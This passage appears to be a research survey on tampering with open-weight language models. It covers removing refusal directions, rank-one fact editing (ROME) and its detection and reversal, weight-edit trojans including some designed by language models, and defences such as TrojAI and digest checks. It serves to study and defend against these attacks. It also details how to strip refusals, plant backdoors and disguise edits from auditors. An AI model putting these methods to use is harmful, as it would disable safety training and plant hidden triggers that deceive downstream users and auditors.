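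The study gives some evidence that different kinds of refusal use partly separate directions. Using a direction computed from hacking requests lowered Kimi K2's refusals of cybersecurity requests from 100% to 7% on the company's own test, but the model still refused all requests for explicit content. The effect was weaker on public benchmarks, where cybercrime refusals fell from 88% to 51% and misinformation refusals from 98% to 74%.

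A model that resists this recipe may not resist other methods. Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other tools can remove refusals from Mistral Large. They also classified a 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small model as resistant. But Young later cut refusals in a Mistral Small model of the same size from 74% to 4%.

### Older and newer releases compared

Young's study, from November 2026, is the most direct test of whether refusal is harder to remove from newer models. Young examined a claim by the developer of Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), a newer removal method, that deleting directions works on older models but often fails on the latest ones. For each matrix it edits, ARA searches for a low-rank change that makes the outputs for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones, while keeping the outputs for harmless requests the same. It does this without looking for a refusal direction.

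Young compared five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same developer. Young applied ARA and at least three direction-based methods to every model, with the same nominal search budget and the same cap on drift, a measure of how far the edited model's predictions on harmless requests move from the original's. Young then tested the edited models on 972 harmful requests not used in the search and counted the remaining refusals with WildGuard, an automatic classifier.

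The table's first three numeric columns show the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. The last column shows the lowest refusal rate that any of the main edits reached.

| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based removal (average) | After ARA | Lowest refusal rate, older and newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 | 3.9%, 14.0% |
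| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 | 26.6%, 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 | 3.6%, 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 3.7%, 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 | 4.7%, 18.0% |

Refusal was not always harder to remove from newer models. The difference in refusal rate between the newer and older model in each pair ranged from −1 to +37 points after direction-based removal and from −26 to +34 after ARA. In three pairs, the newer model already refused more before any edit, which accounts for most or all of its higher refusal rate after direction-based removal. OLMo is the clearest exception. Its two original models refused about equally often, but the newer one kept far more refusals after direction-based removal. ARA worked about equally well on both.

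Chance could explain many of the other differences. The search for a good edit is partly random, and Young ran it only once for each combination of method and model in the four larger pairs. When Young repeated all ten searches for the small pair, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The 14.2-point ARA difference in that pair disappeared on repetition.

Young used these repeats to estimate run-to-run variation for the larger models, assuming either that it is constant in percentage points or that it is smaller near 0% and 100%. Only the OLMo increase after direction-based removal exceeded the estimated variation under both assumptions. Even that result is uncertain, because it would fall within the variation at the upper end of the second estimate.

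### Architecture, prompts and judges

The models in each pair also differed in more than release date. The newer Qwen models use a different mix of attention layers, the newer model in the small pair is smaller than the older one, and training data and methods changed. Young did not measure how many directions refusal occupies in these models, so the OLMo result does not settle whether refusal uses one direction or many.

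Another complication is that the Gemma and OLMo models rescale each layer's output, coordinate by coordinate, before adding it to the residual stream. This rescaling can restore part of a deleted direction. For example, let r = (0.6, 0.8) and suppose an edited layer produces (4, −3). This output has no component along r, because 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. If the model then doubles the first coordinate, the output becomes (8, −3), and its component along r is 0.6 × 8 − 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

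Young corrected one direction-based method for this effect, and refusals fell in all four affected models. They fell by 19.9 points in Gemma 4 31B, but the corrected edit also lowered that model's average capability by 21.4 points. The gap between the newer and older OLMo models under this method shrank only from 61 to 57 points, so rescaling explains little of it.

Gemma 4 31B also shows that testing only one removal method can be misleading. It refused 89.3% of requests before any edit, 90.1% after plain difference-in-means removal, and 0.6% after ARA.

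The results also depended on the test requests. Young compiled 200 of the 972 requests from collections of malicious-code prompts, and the rest came from four public test sets. After direction-based removal, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate was 49.3 percentage points higher than the older one's on the malicious-code requests, but 6.8 points lower on the public sets. The OLMo increase appeared in both groups but was much larger on the public sets.

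All of these figures rely on automatic judges. Removal tools commonly detect refusals by searching for refusal phrases near the start of an answer, and Young compared this method with WildGuard on 42 edited models. The average refusal rates differed by only half a point, but the rates for individual models differed by an average of 7 points, in either direction. When Young searched the full answers, phrase matching gave a refusal rate 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's, mainly because disclaimers often appear late in long answers that otherwise comply.

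No human checked the labels, so neither method can be taken as correct. WildGuard and the OLMo models also come from the same developer, which trained the OLMo models partly on prompts from WildGuard's dataset. With a second judge from a different developer, the OLMo increase was still large, at 32.3 points instead of 36.9.

### The lowest refusal rate an attacker can reach

An attacker can keep whichever edit works best, and for every newer model, at least one of Young's main edits cut the refusal rate to 18% or less. On one data-center GPU, a typical search for the larger models took 18 minutes with a direction-based method and 81 minutes with ARA.

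Young also tested eight stripped copies that other people had already published, and four of them refused less often than the study's best edit of the same model. A public copy of Qwen3.8 27B refused 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14.0% for Young's best version. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the model with the best evidence of resistance to direction-based removal, a public copy refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8% for Young's best version. These four copies differed more from the original models than Young's best edits did, but their average capability scores were within one point of the originals' scores.

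## Changing one fact with a rank-one edit

Refusal affects a model's answers to thousands of different requests, but anyone who holds the weights can also make a much narrower change and replace a single fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* with a rank-one change to one matrix, two years before the work on the refusal direction. They meant their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), as a tool for studying how models store knowledge. They tested it on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), which are now very old. Researchers still use ROME as a standard baseline, including in work on malicious edits.

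### Tracing a fact through the model

GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find out which parts of the model this depends on. They ran the prompt normally and recorded every activation. They then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from producing "Seattle". Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored the recorded activation at one token and one layer. If this brings back "Seattle", the restored activation must carry information about the answer.

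Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward layers had a larger effect at that token than attention layers (6.6 points against 1.6). Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that later attention layers copy the result to the end of the prompt.

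### A weight matrix as a store of keys and values

Meng and colleagues treat a feed-forward layer's internal activation vector k as a key that identifies the subject. The layer multiplies k by its final matrix W, and they treat the output Wk as the stored value, which contains the subject's properties. If the columns of a matrix K are many keys and the columns of V are their values, then WK ≈ V.

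Changing a fact means giving one key, k\*, a new value, v\*. The new matrix Ŵ has to satisfy Ŵk\* = v\* exactly, and among all the matrices that do, the best one keeps ŴK as close as possible to V in total squared error. This problem has a closed-form solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Here v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the new value and the old one. The denominator is a number that scales the edit to close the gap exactly. C = KKᵀ is the covariance matrix of the keys (without subtracting their mean), which describes how large ordinary keys tend to be along each direction. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text.

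The edit has rank one. For any other key k, it changes the layer's output by Λ(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k), which is zero whenever k\*ᵀC⁻¹k is zero.

For example, let W and C both be the two-dimensional identity matrix, and let k\* = (1, 1) and v\* = (3, 1). The old value is Wk\* = (1, 1), so the gap is (2, 0). The denominator is 1 + 1 = 2, which gives Λ = (1, 0). The edit is therefore

ΔW = [[1, 1], [0, 0]]

and the new matrix is [[2, 1], [0, 1]]. It sends (1, 1) to (3, 1), as required. The perpendicular key (1, −1) keeps its old value, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. But the key (1, 0), which overlaps with k\*, moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0).

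When ordinary keys use some directions more than others, the covariance shifts the edit's damage toward the directions they use less. Suppose they use the first coordinate more, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula now gives ΔW = [[0.4, 1.6], [0, 0]]. The key (1, 1) still gets the value (3, 1), but the change in the output for (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0.4, while the change for (0, 1) rises from 1 to 1.6.

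To apply the formula, the editor also needs k\* and v\*. The key, k\*, is the layer's average activation at the last token of the subject's name, taken over several contexts. The value, v\*, comes from a numerical search for a vector that makes the model give the new answer without changing its general description of the subject. This search uses gradients, which deleting the refusal direction does not require.

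### How well the edits worked

Meng and colleagues made 10,000 separate edits to GPT-2 XL using zsRE, a set of factual questions. The edited models gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, and 88.1% of the time when the question was reworded. Accuracy on unrelated facts did not change, but it was only 24.2% before the edits, and a random unrelated fact is unlikely to reveal damage.

They therefore built a harder test, CounterFact, from 21,919 false statements, and tested 7,500 of them on GPT-2 XL and 2,000 on GPT-J. Success is the share of edits after which the false answer is more probable than the true one. Generalization is the same share for reworded prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer is still more probable than the false one.

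| Model | Success | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, one layer fine-tuned | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, one layer fine-tuned | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Fine-tuning also taught the models the false fact, but it often gave similar subjects the same false property. ROME mostly avoided this. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he worked with "a fellow physician" and had invented the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy, a mistake it had also made before the edit. The success figures are somewhat inflated, because an edit counts as a success if the model rates the false answer as more probable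 than the true one, even if the false answer isn't its first choice.

ROME also works on more recent models, but its side effects look larger. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used ROME to insert false facts into three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The edited Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models gave the false answer more than 99% of the time, and the Mistral model 87%. But the models kept their original answers to only 41% to 50% of the questions the edit should not have affected. This test is stricter than CounterFact's specificity test, because any change to the answer counts as a failure.

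### One-way facts and collapsing models

ROME changes what a model answers about a subject, but the change often doesn't carry over to related facts. Meng and colleagues point out that editing "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" leaves "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" unchanged, so changing both takes two edits. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) found serious failures of this kind in most existing editing methods. The cause may lie partly in the model, since *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a dataset of relations can lead a model to represent them in a form that carries an edit over to the reverse fact.

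Models also often fail to use edited facts in multi-step reasoning. Mao and colleagues asked questions that combine an edited fact with others, such as who leads the country where a certain person was born. Llama 3 recalled the edited facts 100% of the time, but it reached the answer that follows from them only 21% of the time, up from 16% before the edits. An attacker can therefore change a model's answer to a direct question much more easily than its answers to questions that depend on the edited fact.

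Repeated edits can ruin a model. Early users of ROME found that even one edit sometimes reduced a model to repeating a single word. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) traced this to a mistake in the original code, which used an averaged key in some parts of the formula and the key from a single prompt in others. The denominator k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* is always positive when the same key is used throughout, but mixing two keys can bring it close to zero, which would make the edit enormous. The corrected code produced much smaller edits and no sudden collapse.

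The correction did not remove the gradual damage, however. With the corrected code, the success rate after 5,000 consecutive edits to GPT-J was 97.9%, compared with 62.4% with the original. But specificity was only 59.5%, compared with 80.6% when Gupta and colleagues made each edit to a fresh copy of the model. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes such damage to gradual distortion of the directions along which a weight matrix has its largest effects and which also support the model's general abilities.

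Newer editing methods keep working through more edits. In *HiEdit* (2026), a method that chooses different layers for different facts still worked after 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, while competing methods often produced broken text or lost earlier edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the methods that keep working after many edits all rescale each update using running statistics from earlier ones, and that they collapse immediately without this step. Failure after many edits matters to a developer who wants to keep a model up to date, but hardly matters to an attacker who wants to change one fact.

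### A small edit can change a fact that the model stores elsewhere

ROME's success seems to support the idea that a fact is stored in the middle layers that causal tracing picks out. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this by comparing individual facts. If editing works by replacing what a layer stores, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds the fact.

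"Does Localization Inform Editing?" took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced which layers seemed to store each one, and tried to edit it at several layers. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that people usually edit, but editing those usual layers changed these facts just as well. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

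The layer's large share probably reflects poor results at the last layer alone. At every other layer tested, the edits achieved on average more than 96% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability. An editor could therefore choose almost any layer without knowing where the fact was stored.

Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and using other editing methods, but tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. An edit at one layer may override information that the model gathers at others. Their main experiments used short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

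*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found something similar for truthfulness in Alpaca 7B, an early chat model. Earlier work had picked out 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads (units within attention layers) as where it represents truth, and simple edits worked much better there than on random heads. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did equally well. When they edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five worked as well as retraining across all the heads, and none of the five had looked special beforehand.

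A rank-one edit can change a fact even if the model does not store it in one place. The size of the edit shows how much an attacker has to add, which may be much less than what the model uses to represent the fact.

This is a problem for redundancy as a defense. An attacker who deletes a behavior has to disable every backup, but one who overrides a fact only has to add a signal strong enough to outweigh the remaining copies. If refusal can be overridden this way, backup mechanisms will protect it better against attackers who delete directions than against those who add a new response.

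### Malicious edits

There is some evidence that fact edits can affect safety training. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which researchers used ROME to insert one unethical answer into a model, which then gave more unethical answers on other topics. In another experiment, inserting one gender-biased sentence into Llama 3 increased most other kinds of bias that the researchers measured. Other researchers have inserted false medical claims, spread false facts from an edited model to unedited ones in conversation, and used edits to plant trojans.

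The position paper argues that these methods suit attackers because they need few resources, are freely available and are hard to notice. ROME needs one example of the new fact, changes less than 1% of the weights and does not slow the model down. Sites that host open models let anyone upload a modified copy and describe it as an improvement, and the sites don't check what has changed. But all the examples are research demonstrations, so they show that such attacks are possible without showing that they are common.

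In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao and colleagues studied this more systematically and found that familiar, commonsense falsehoods were easier to insert than obscure ones. They also checked whether ordinary benchmarks would reveal the edits. After they inserted five false facts, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 62.2% to 61.1% on yes-or-no questions, from 33.0% to 31.9% on general knowledge, and from 85.2% to 83.9% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A buyer or regulator who looked only at these scores would have little reason to suspect tampering.

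But ROME edits are easier to detect than those scores suggest, because in the same study they changed about half or more of the answers to questions unrelated to the edit. Someone who could compare these answers with the original model's would have a good chance of noticing. Removing refusal is much easier to detect, since one harmful request usually reveals it.

### Tracing and reversing edits

If an edited model is a copy of a known public release, a defender can compare the two files and restore any matrix that differs. This is harder if the original is unavailable, or if the copy also contains changes that the defender wants to keep.

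In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the edited object, the new answer that the attacker wants the model to give. They assumed that the defender has the edited model but does not know the original matrix, the edited fact or the prompt used to insert it.

To do this, they collected 600 edited matrices and the answer each edit had inserted. They placed the matrices in the model one at a time, gave the model a fixed, meaningless input, and trained the other weights in one layer so that the model would produce the inserted answer. They could then put in a new edited matrix and read the answer from the model's output. This worked for 91% to 99% of single ROME edits, depending on the model, and for at least 87% when the kind of fact was not in the training set.

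The reversal method needs no training. It uses singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one components, ordered by size. A ROME edit makes the new fact so prominent that most of the edit tends to end up in the few largest components. Youssef and colleagues removed up to 15 of these and checked whether the model then predicted the same next token as the original model.

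| Model | Edited object identified | Original answer restored | Edited answer remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 62.9% | 26.1% |

The results are best for the oldest and smallest model. The reversal figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they use the number of components that worked best for each model, which a defender could not identify without the original answers. Removing 15 components from Llama 3 did not lower its scores on six standard language tasks. Mao and colleagues describe weight edits as hard to undo without the original model, but they report reversal experiments only for edits made through the prompt.

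To trace an edit, the defender also needs examples of edits made with the same kind of method. Youssef and colleagues made theirs from the original model, which a defender in this scenario would not have. Even then, tracing recovers only the object of the fact. A defender who learned that someone had inserted "Glasgow" would not know that the edit concerned the headquarters of the Greek army.

An adaptive attacker can avoid tracing by using a different editor. AlphaEdit, a later method, restricts each edit to directions that the model's other knowledge barely uses, which makes the new fact less prominent in the matrix. Tracing identified the object of an AlphaEdit edit only 1.9% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 2.8% in Llama 3. Reversal still restored up to 81% of the original answers in GPT-2 XL and 64% in Llama 3, but these best results required removing 475 and 2,162 components, respectively.

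Removing the largest components also erases any useful edits. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to undo only chosen edits by shrinking individual entries within those components. They made 100 ROME edits to Llama 3 8B, then tried to reverse 50 of them. Their method restored the original answer for 76% of the facts targeted for reversal and preserved the edited answer for 84% of the others. Removing whole components restored 79% but preserved only 31%. A simpler method, editing the model again to write the old answers back in, restored 76% and preserved 91%. Both selective methods require the defender to know which facts to reverse.

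A defender who has the original weights can often find out which subject was edited. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, and multiplying this by C gives Λk\*ᵀ, in which every row is a multiple of the subject's key. In the two-dimensional example, where C is the identity, the only nonzero row of ΔW is (1, 1), the key itself. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, extended this idea to methods that edit many facts at once. They compared the recovered keys with the keys of candidate subjects and correctly identified 93% to 100% of the edited subjects, even for AlphaEdit.

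This only works if the true subjects are on the list. Sun and colleagues also showed how to disguise an edit by mixing in the keys of unrelated subjects. In a test with 100 edited facts, the true subjects had a nearly perfect average rank of 51 without the disguise and 394 with it, while 96% of the edits still succeeded. They designed the disguise to protect private information that a developer has edited out of a model, but an attacker could use it to hide a false fact from an auditor.

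## Inserting trojans by editing weights

A trojan is harder to find than an edited fact because it stays inactive until its trigger appears. Everyone who asks about an edited fact gets the new answer, so someone may notice. To insert a trojan, an attacker adds a compact association between the trigger and a response, and doesn't have to remove any safety feature.

People who download a model without refusals usually know what they are getting, but someone who downloads a model with a trojan may think it is the original or an improved version. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who downloads a clean model, edits it, and uploads it again as a capable general-purpose model. The attacker can then use the trigger on any product built with the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) points out that many developers reuse the same models because training is expensive,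 so one compromised popular model can affect many downstream users.

### BadEdit and MEGen

The first attacks of this kind adapted fact editing, and their results are now mainly of historical interest. A fact edit with ROME needs one key, the activation that identifies the subject. A trigger produces a different key in each context, so BadEdit uses several keys. It needs 15 clean examples and their 15 poisoned counterparts, so its change to each matrix has a rank of at most 30.

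The main experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older models on which Meng and colleagues had tested ROME. The edit took 120 seconds for GPT-2 XL and 380 for GPT-J. Across four tasks, the edited models gave the attacker's response to 96% to 100% of inputs with the trigger, and their performance on ordinary inputs changed by less than one percentage point in most tests. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on the same 15 examples worked only 74% of the time and lowered the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test by about a quarter.

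The trojans still worked 85% to 100% of the time after the researchers fine-tuned the edited models on a full set of clean data. Users therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a downloaded model for their own task will remove a trojan.

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024) edited two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Baichuan 2, in *MEGen*. They report needing fewer than 30 examples, and the longest edit they timed took 243 seconds. In Llama 2, the trojan worked on at least 99.8% of sentiment questions and 92% to 98% of news summaries. Without the trigger, the harmful content appeared in at most 1.4% of answers. The edited model still did the task and added the attacker's content to its answer, which makes the output look more natural than a fixed phrase would.

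### Why BadEdit did worse on newer models

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a May 2026 review by Li, Liu and colleagues, repeated the BadEdit attack on three newer models. The table compares the review's results with the original ones for GPT-2 XL. Accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the edited model classified correctly. Random guessing would score 50% on sentiment and 25% on news topics.

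| Model | Layers | Sentiment: attack success | Sentiment: accuracy | Topic: attack success | Topic: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (2024 result) | 48 | 100% | 57.8% | 99.95% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 20.7% | 61.7% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 1.7% | 49.9% | 40.0% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 10.9% | 81.9% | 0% | 51.5% |

The review suggests that newer models are larger and deeper, so their later layers dilute an edit to only two layers. This is plausible in principle, since the edit's share of the residual stream may shrink as later layers add to it.

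But the models in the table don't fit this explanation. All three newer models have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL and are smaller than GPT-J, where BadEdit also worked. The original BadEdit paper also reports success rates of 92% to 100% on Falcon 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B after editing only two layers in each. In GPT-2 XL, edits to the last five layers worked notably less well than edits to the middle ones, although they had the fewest later layers to dilute them. The method also partly accounts for later layers, because it searches for a value that produces the attacker's response at the model's output.

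The test may explain part of the difference. Llama 3.2 3B was no better than chance on sentiment, and both Llama models were close to chance on topics. The success rate counts only inputs that the model originally classified correctly, so some of these percentages may be based on few examples. But low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 XL was also poor at sentiment and the attack on it still worked perfectly. Nobody has yet measured how much of the edit's effect survives at each later layer, which would test the dilution explanation directly.

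These results are also only weak evidence that the newer models resist trojans in general. Li, Liu and colleagues planted trojans in the same three models by fine-tuning on data that was 1% poisoned, and these trojans worked 64% to 72% of the time. They also tested a malicious adapter, which a user might download and merge into a model. It cut the refusal rate of the chat version of Qwen3 4B from about 98% to about 10%, while accuracy on an ordinary task fell by only about a point. An attacker can use one of these methods if BadEdit fails.

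### Language models as editors

BadEdit and MEGen both required researchers to design the edit. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (November 2026), Wang, Lu and Li tested whether a language model could design one instead. They gave five models the weights of a target network and a plain-language description of the trojan. The models had no examples from the task and could not run the target or compute gradients.

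The researchers targeted a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, a larger one that classifies photographs, and Qwen2.5 0.5B, a small language model they had fine-tuned to classify news. The table shows how often each trojan worked.

| Editing model | Digits | Photographs | News (Qwen2.5 0.5B) | News accuracy after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.5% |
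| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 0.9% | 94.5% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% | 100% | 0.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 94.8% |

Before any edit, the news classifier had an accuracy of 94.8% and gave the attacker's answer to 0.9% of inputs with the trigger. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra planted a working trojan in it. Astra changed 119,300 parameters, or 0.02% of the total, while Hy4 changed 11.3 million with almost no effect. Astra also succeeded on two other versions of the same Qwen model.

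An edit that changes few parameters can still do a lot of damage. Of the successful edits to the photograph classifier, the one by DeepSeek's model changed the fewest parameters, but it lowered the classifier's accuracy from 92.0% to 69.5%. The edit also made the classifier give the attacker's answer for 24% of ordinary photographs of other things, which would make the tampering easy to notice.

The study has no complete record of attempts, so it shows that such edits are possible but not how often a request for one would succeed. The only language model it targeted is very small, and the researchers tested which label the model ranked higher rather than what text it would generate.

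Editing is much easier if the editor can test its work. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek's model several hundred labeled reviews and let it run the target and revise its edits. It planted a trojan that reversed the target's judgment of positive reviews. In 18 sessions on three language models of 0.8 to 3 billion parameters, the trojans worked 99.2% of the time on average. Each took an average of 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74. The same DeepSeek model had almost completely failed on a smaller language model when it couldn't run the target. The tasks and examples also differed, so feedback may not account for the whole improvement, but the first attempts in these sessions were clearly worse than the final ones. The first attempts set off the trojan on 25% to 55% more inputs that merely resembled the trigger. This fell to less than 4% after an average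 of about four versions.

These results fit the dilution explanation, in which later layers weaken an edit, but they also show that an attacker can avoid the problem by editing the last block. One of the three targets was Llama 3.2 1B, where BadEdit had mostly failed. In 17 of the 18 sessions, the final edit was in the model's last block, which has almost nothing after it to dilute the edit. The one edit to a middle block needed a larger change relative to the original weights and lowered the model's math score by 6.25 points.

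### Would redundant refusal help?

Redundancy might help against a trojan meant to switch off refusal. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier edits of this kind often made a model first agree to a harmful request, then refuse or change the subject. The edits forced the first few words, but the model's refusal mechanism still worked and took effect as the answer continued.

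Yin and colleagues instead built a trojan that uses one direction to move the model's activations away from refusal when the trigger is present. They computed this direction as a difference in means, as Arditi and colleagues did for the refusal direction. On a strict test of whether answers were harmful, the triggered attack succeeded 46% to 60% of the time in three chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Without the trigger, the rate was 1% to 6%, close to that of the unedited models. In Llama 3 8B, the attack succeeded 53.5% of the time, compared with 26.7% for an earlier editing method. Answers that began by complying but were not harmful fell from 29.2% with the earlier method to 2.8%. Some of those answers may have been useless rather than refusals.

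A model with a second refusal mechanism might resist this attack, because the trojan acts on only one direction. But an attacker who knows about both mechanisms may not need a bigger edit. The invented model B from earlier refuses if either of two components is more than 2. If a harmful request produces (3, 3), a trojan that subtracts 3 along the first direction leaves (0, 3), and the model still refuses. A trojan that adds the single vector (−2, −2) is also a rank-one edit, but it leaves (1, 1), and the model complies. Redundancy would therefore work better if the second mechanism acted later in the model or in the answer, after the trojan had acted, and could detect the harm again. None of these studies tested a trojan against a model trained to have redundant refusal.

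Redundant refusal mechanisms can't stop a trojan that changes an answer unrelated to refusal, because the trojan doesn't affect them. If a trigger makes a model classify a positive review as negative, the request is harmless and the model has no reason to refuse. The same would be true of a trojan that made a model recommend a particular company or give a false date. A developer would need redundancy in each answer that an attacker might want to change, and even then a strong enough edit might override it, as with facts.

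The victim of a trojan has a reason to keep filters around the model, unlike someone who wants a model without refusals. Yin and colleagues tested a reminder in the prompt to behave safely and two filters that screen the input. These defenses cut the success rate of their trojan in Llama 3 8B from 53.5% to between 10.6% and 14.5%, compared with 1.0% for the unedited model.

### What detection has achieved

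The largest public effort to detect trojans was TrojAI, which began in 2020 under IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models for comparison, but in large models the trace of a trojan becomes too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backward from the model's behavior to find an input that sets off the trojan. It needs far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the program's tests, especially on larger models.

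Neither approach solves the problem for large language models, which Reese and colleagues call a "security crisis". One difficulty is the number of possible triggers. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, and a trigger can also be an abstract idea or something earlier in the conversation. Methods that worked on images often failed on text and needed substantial changes.

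A trojan detector can also flag a shortcut that the model learned by accident. For example, a model that has seen cows mostly on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this much like a deliberate trigger. Finding such a shortcut is still useful, but it doesn't prove that someone tampered with the model. Even when defenders find a planted trojan, they have no reliable way to remove it completely without harming the model's normal performance.

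Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a trojan. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, average scores on general benchmarks stayed within 1.7 points of the original models' scores. Malware scanners may miss it too, because they look for harmful code in a model's files, and a trojan is a behavior in the weights, as Microsoft explains in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

### Checking where a model came from

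Checking whether a file has changed is much easier than finding out what a change does. A developer can publish a digest, a short value computed from the whole file, and sign it so that others can't forge it. If a user computes the digest of a downloaded copy and gets the same value, they can be practically certain that the copy matches the release. This check would catch even the smallest edit by Liu and colleagues, which changed 6,144 of 1.24 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues recommend checking a model's origin as one of several safeguards.

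A matching digest shows only that nobody changed the model after the developer signed it. An employee or intruder could have planted a trojan before then. Yin and colleagues therefore also recommend reproducible build processes, which let others check how a developer produced a model. But almost nobody could afford to repeat the training of a large model.

Digests also can't distinguish harmful changes from useful ones. Many people download a copy because someone has fine-tuned it or compressed it to run on a smaller computer, and either change produces a different digest. As with fact edits, a user who has the original weights can compare them with the copy's. An unexplained low-rank change to one or two matrices would be suspicious.

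Fine-tuning makes this comparison much less informative. When Wang, Lu and Li fine-tuned all of Qwen2.5 0.5B on clean news data, more than 99.99% of its parameters changed. Astra's trojan then changed 0.02%. Someone who compared the final model with the public original would see both sets of changes. To isolate the trojan, they would need the fine-tuned version from just before the attack, which perhaps only the person who made the copy has.

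## Training refusal to survive the loss of several directions

Deleting the refusal direction stops most models from refusing because they have no effective backup. A developer can try to build one before release by training the model to refuse with that direction deleted. Earlier methods delete one direction at a time. A newer method, fail-closed alignment, deletes every refusal direction found so far, so it is a direct test of redundancy as a defense.

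### Training with one direction removed

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) developed ReFAT, a low-compute defense against adversarial prompts, in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They studied four kinds of prompt attack on three models and found that all four pushed the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When the researchers restored the normal component along that direction, the attacks largely stopped working. Training could therefore simulate these attacks by deleting the direction, which avoids a compute-intensive search for adversarial prompts.

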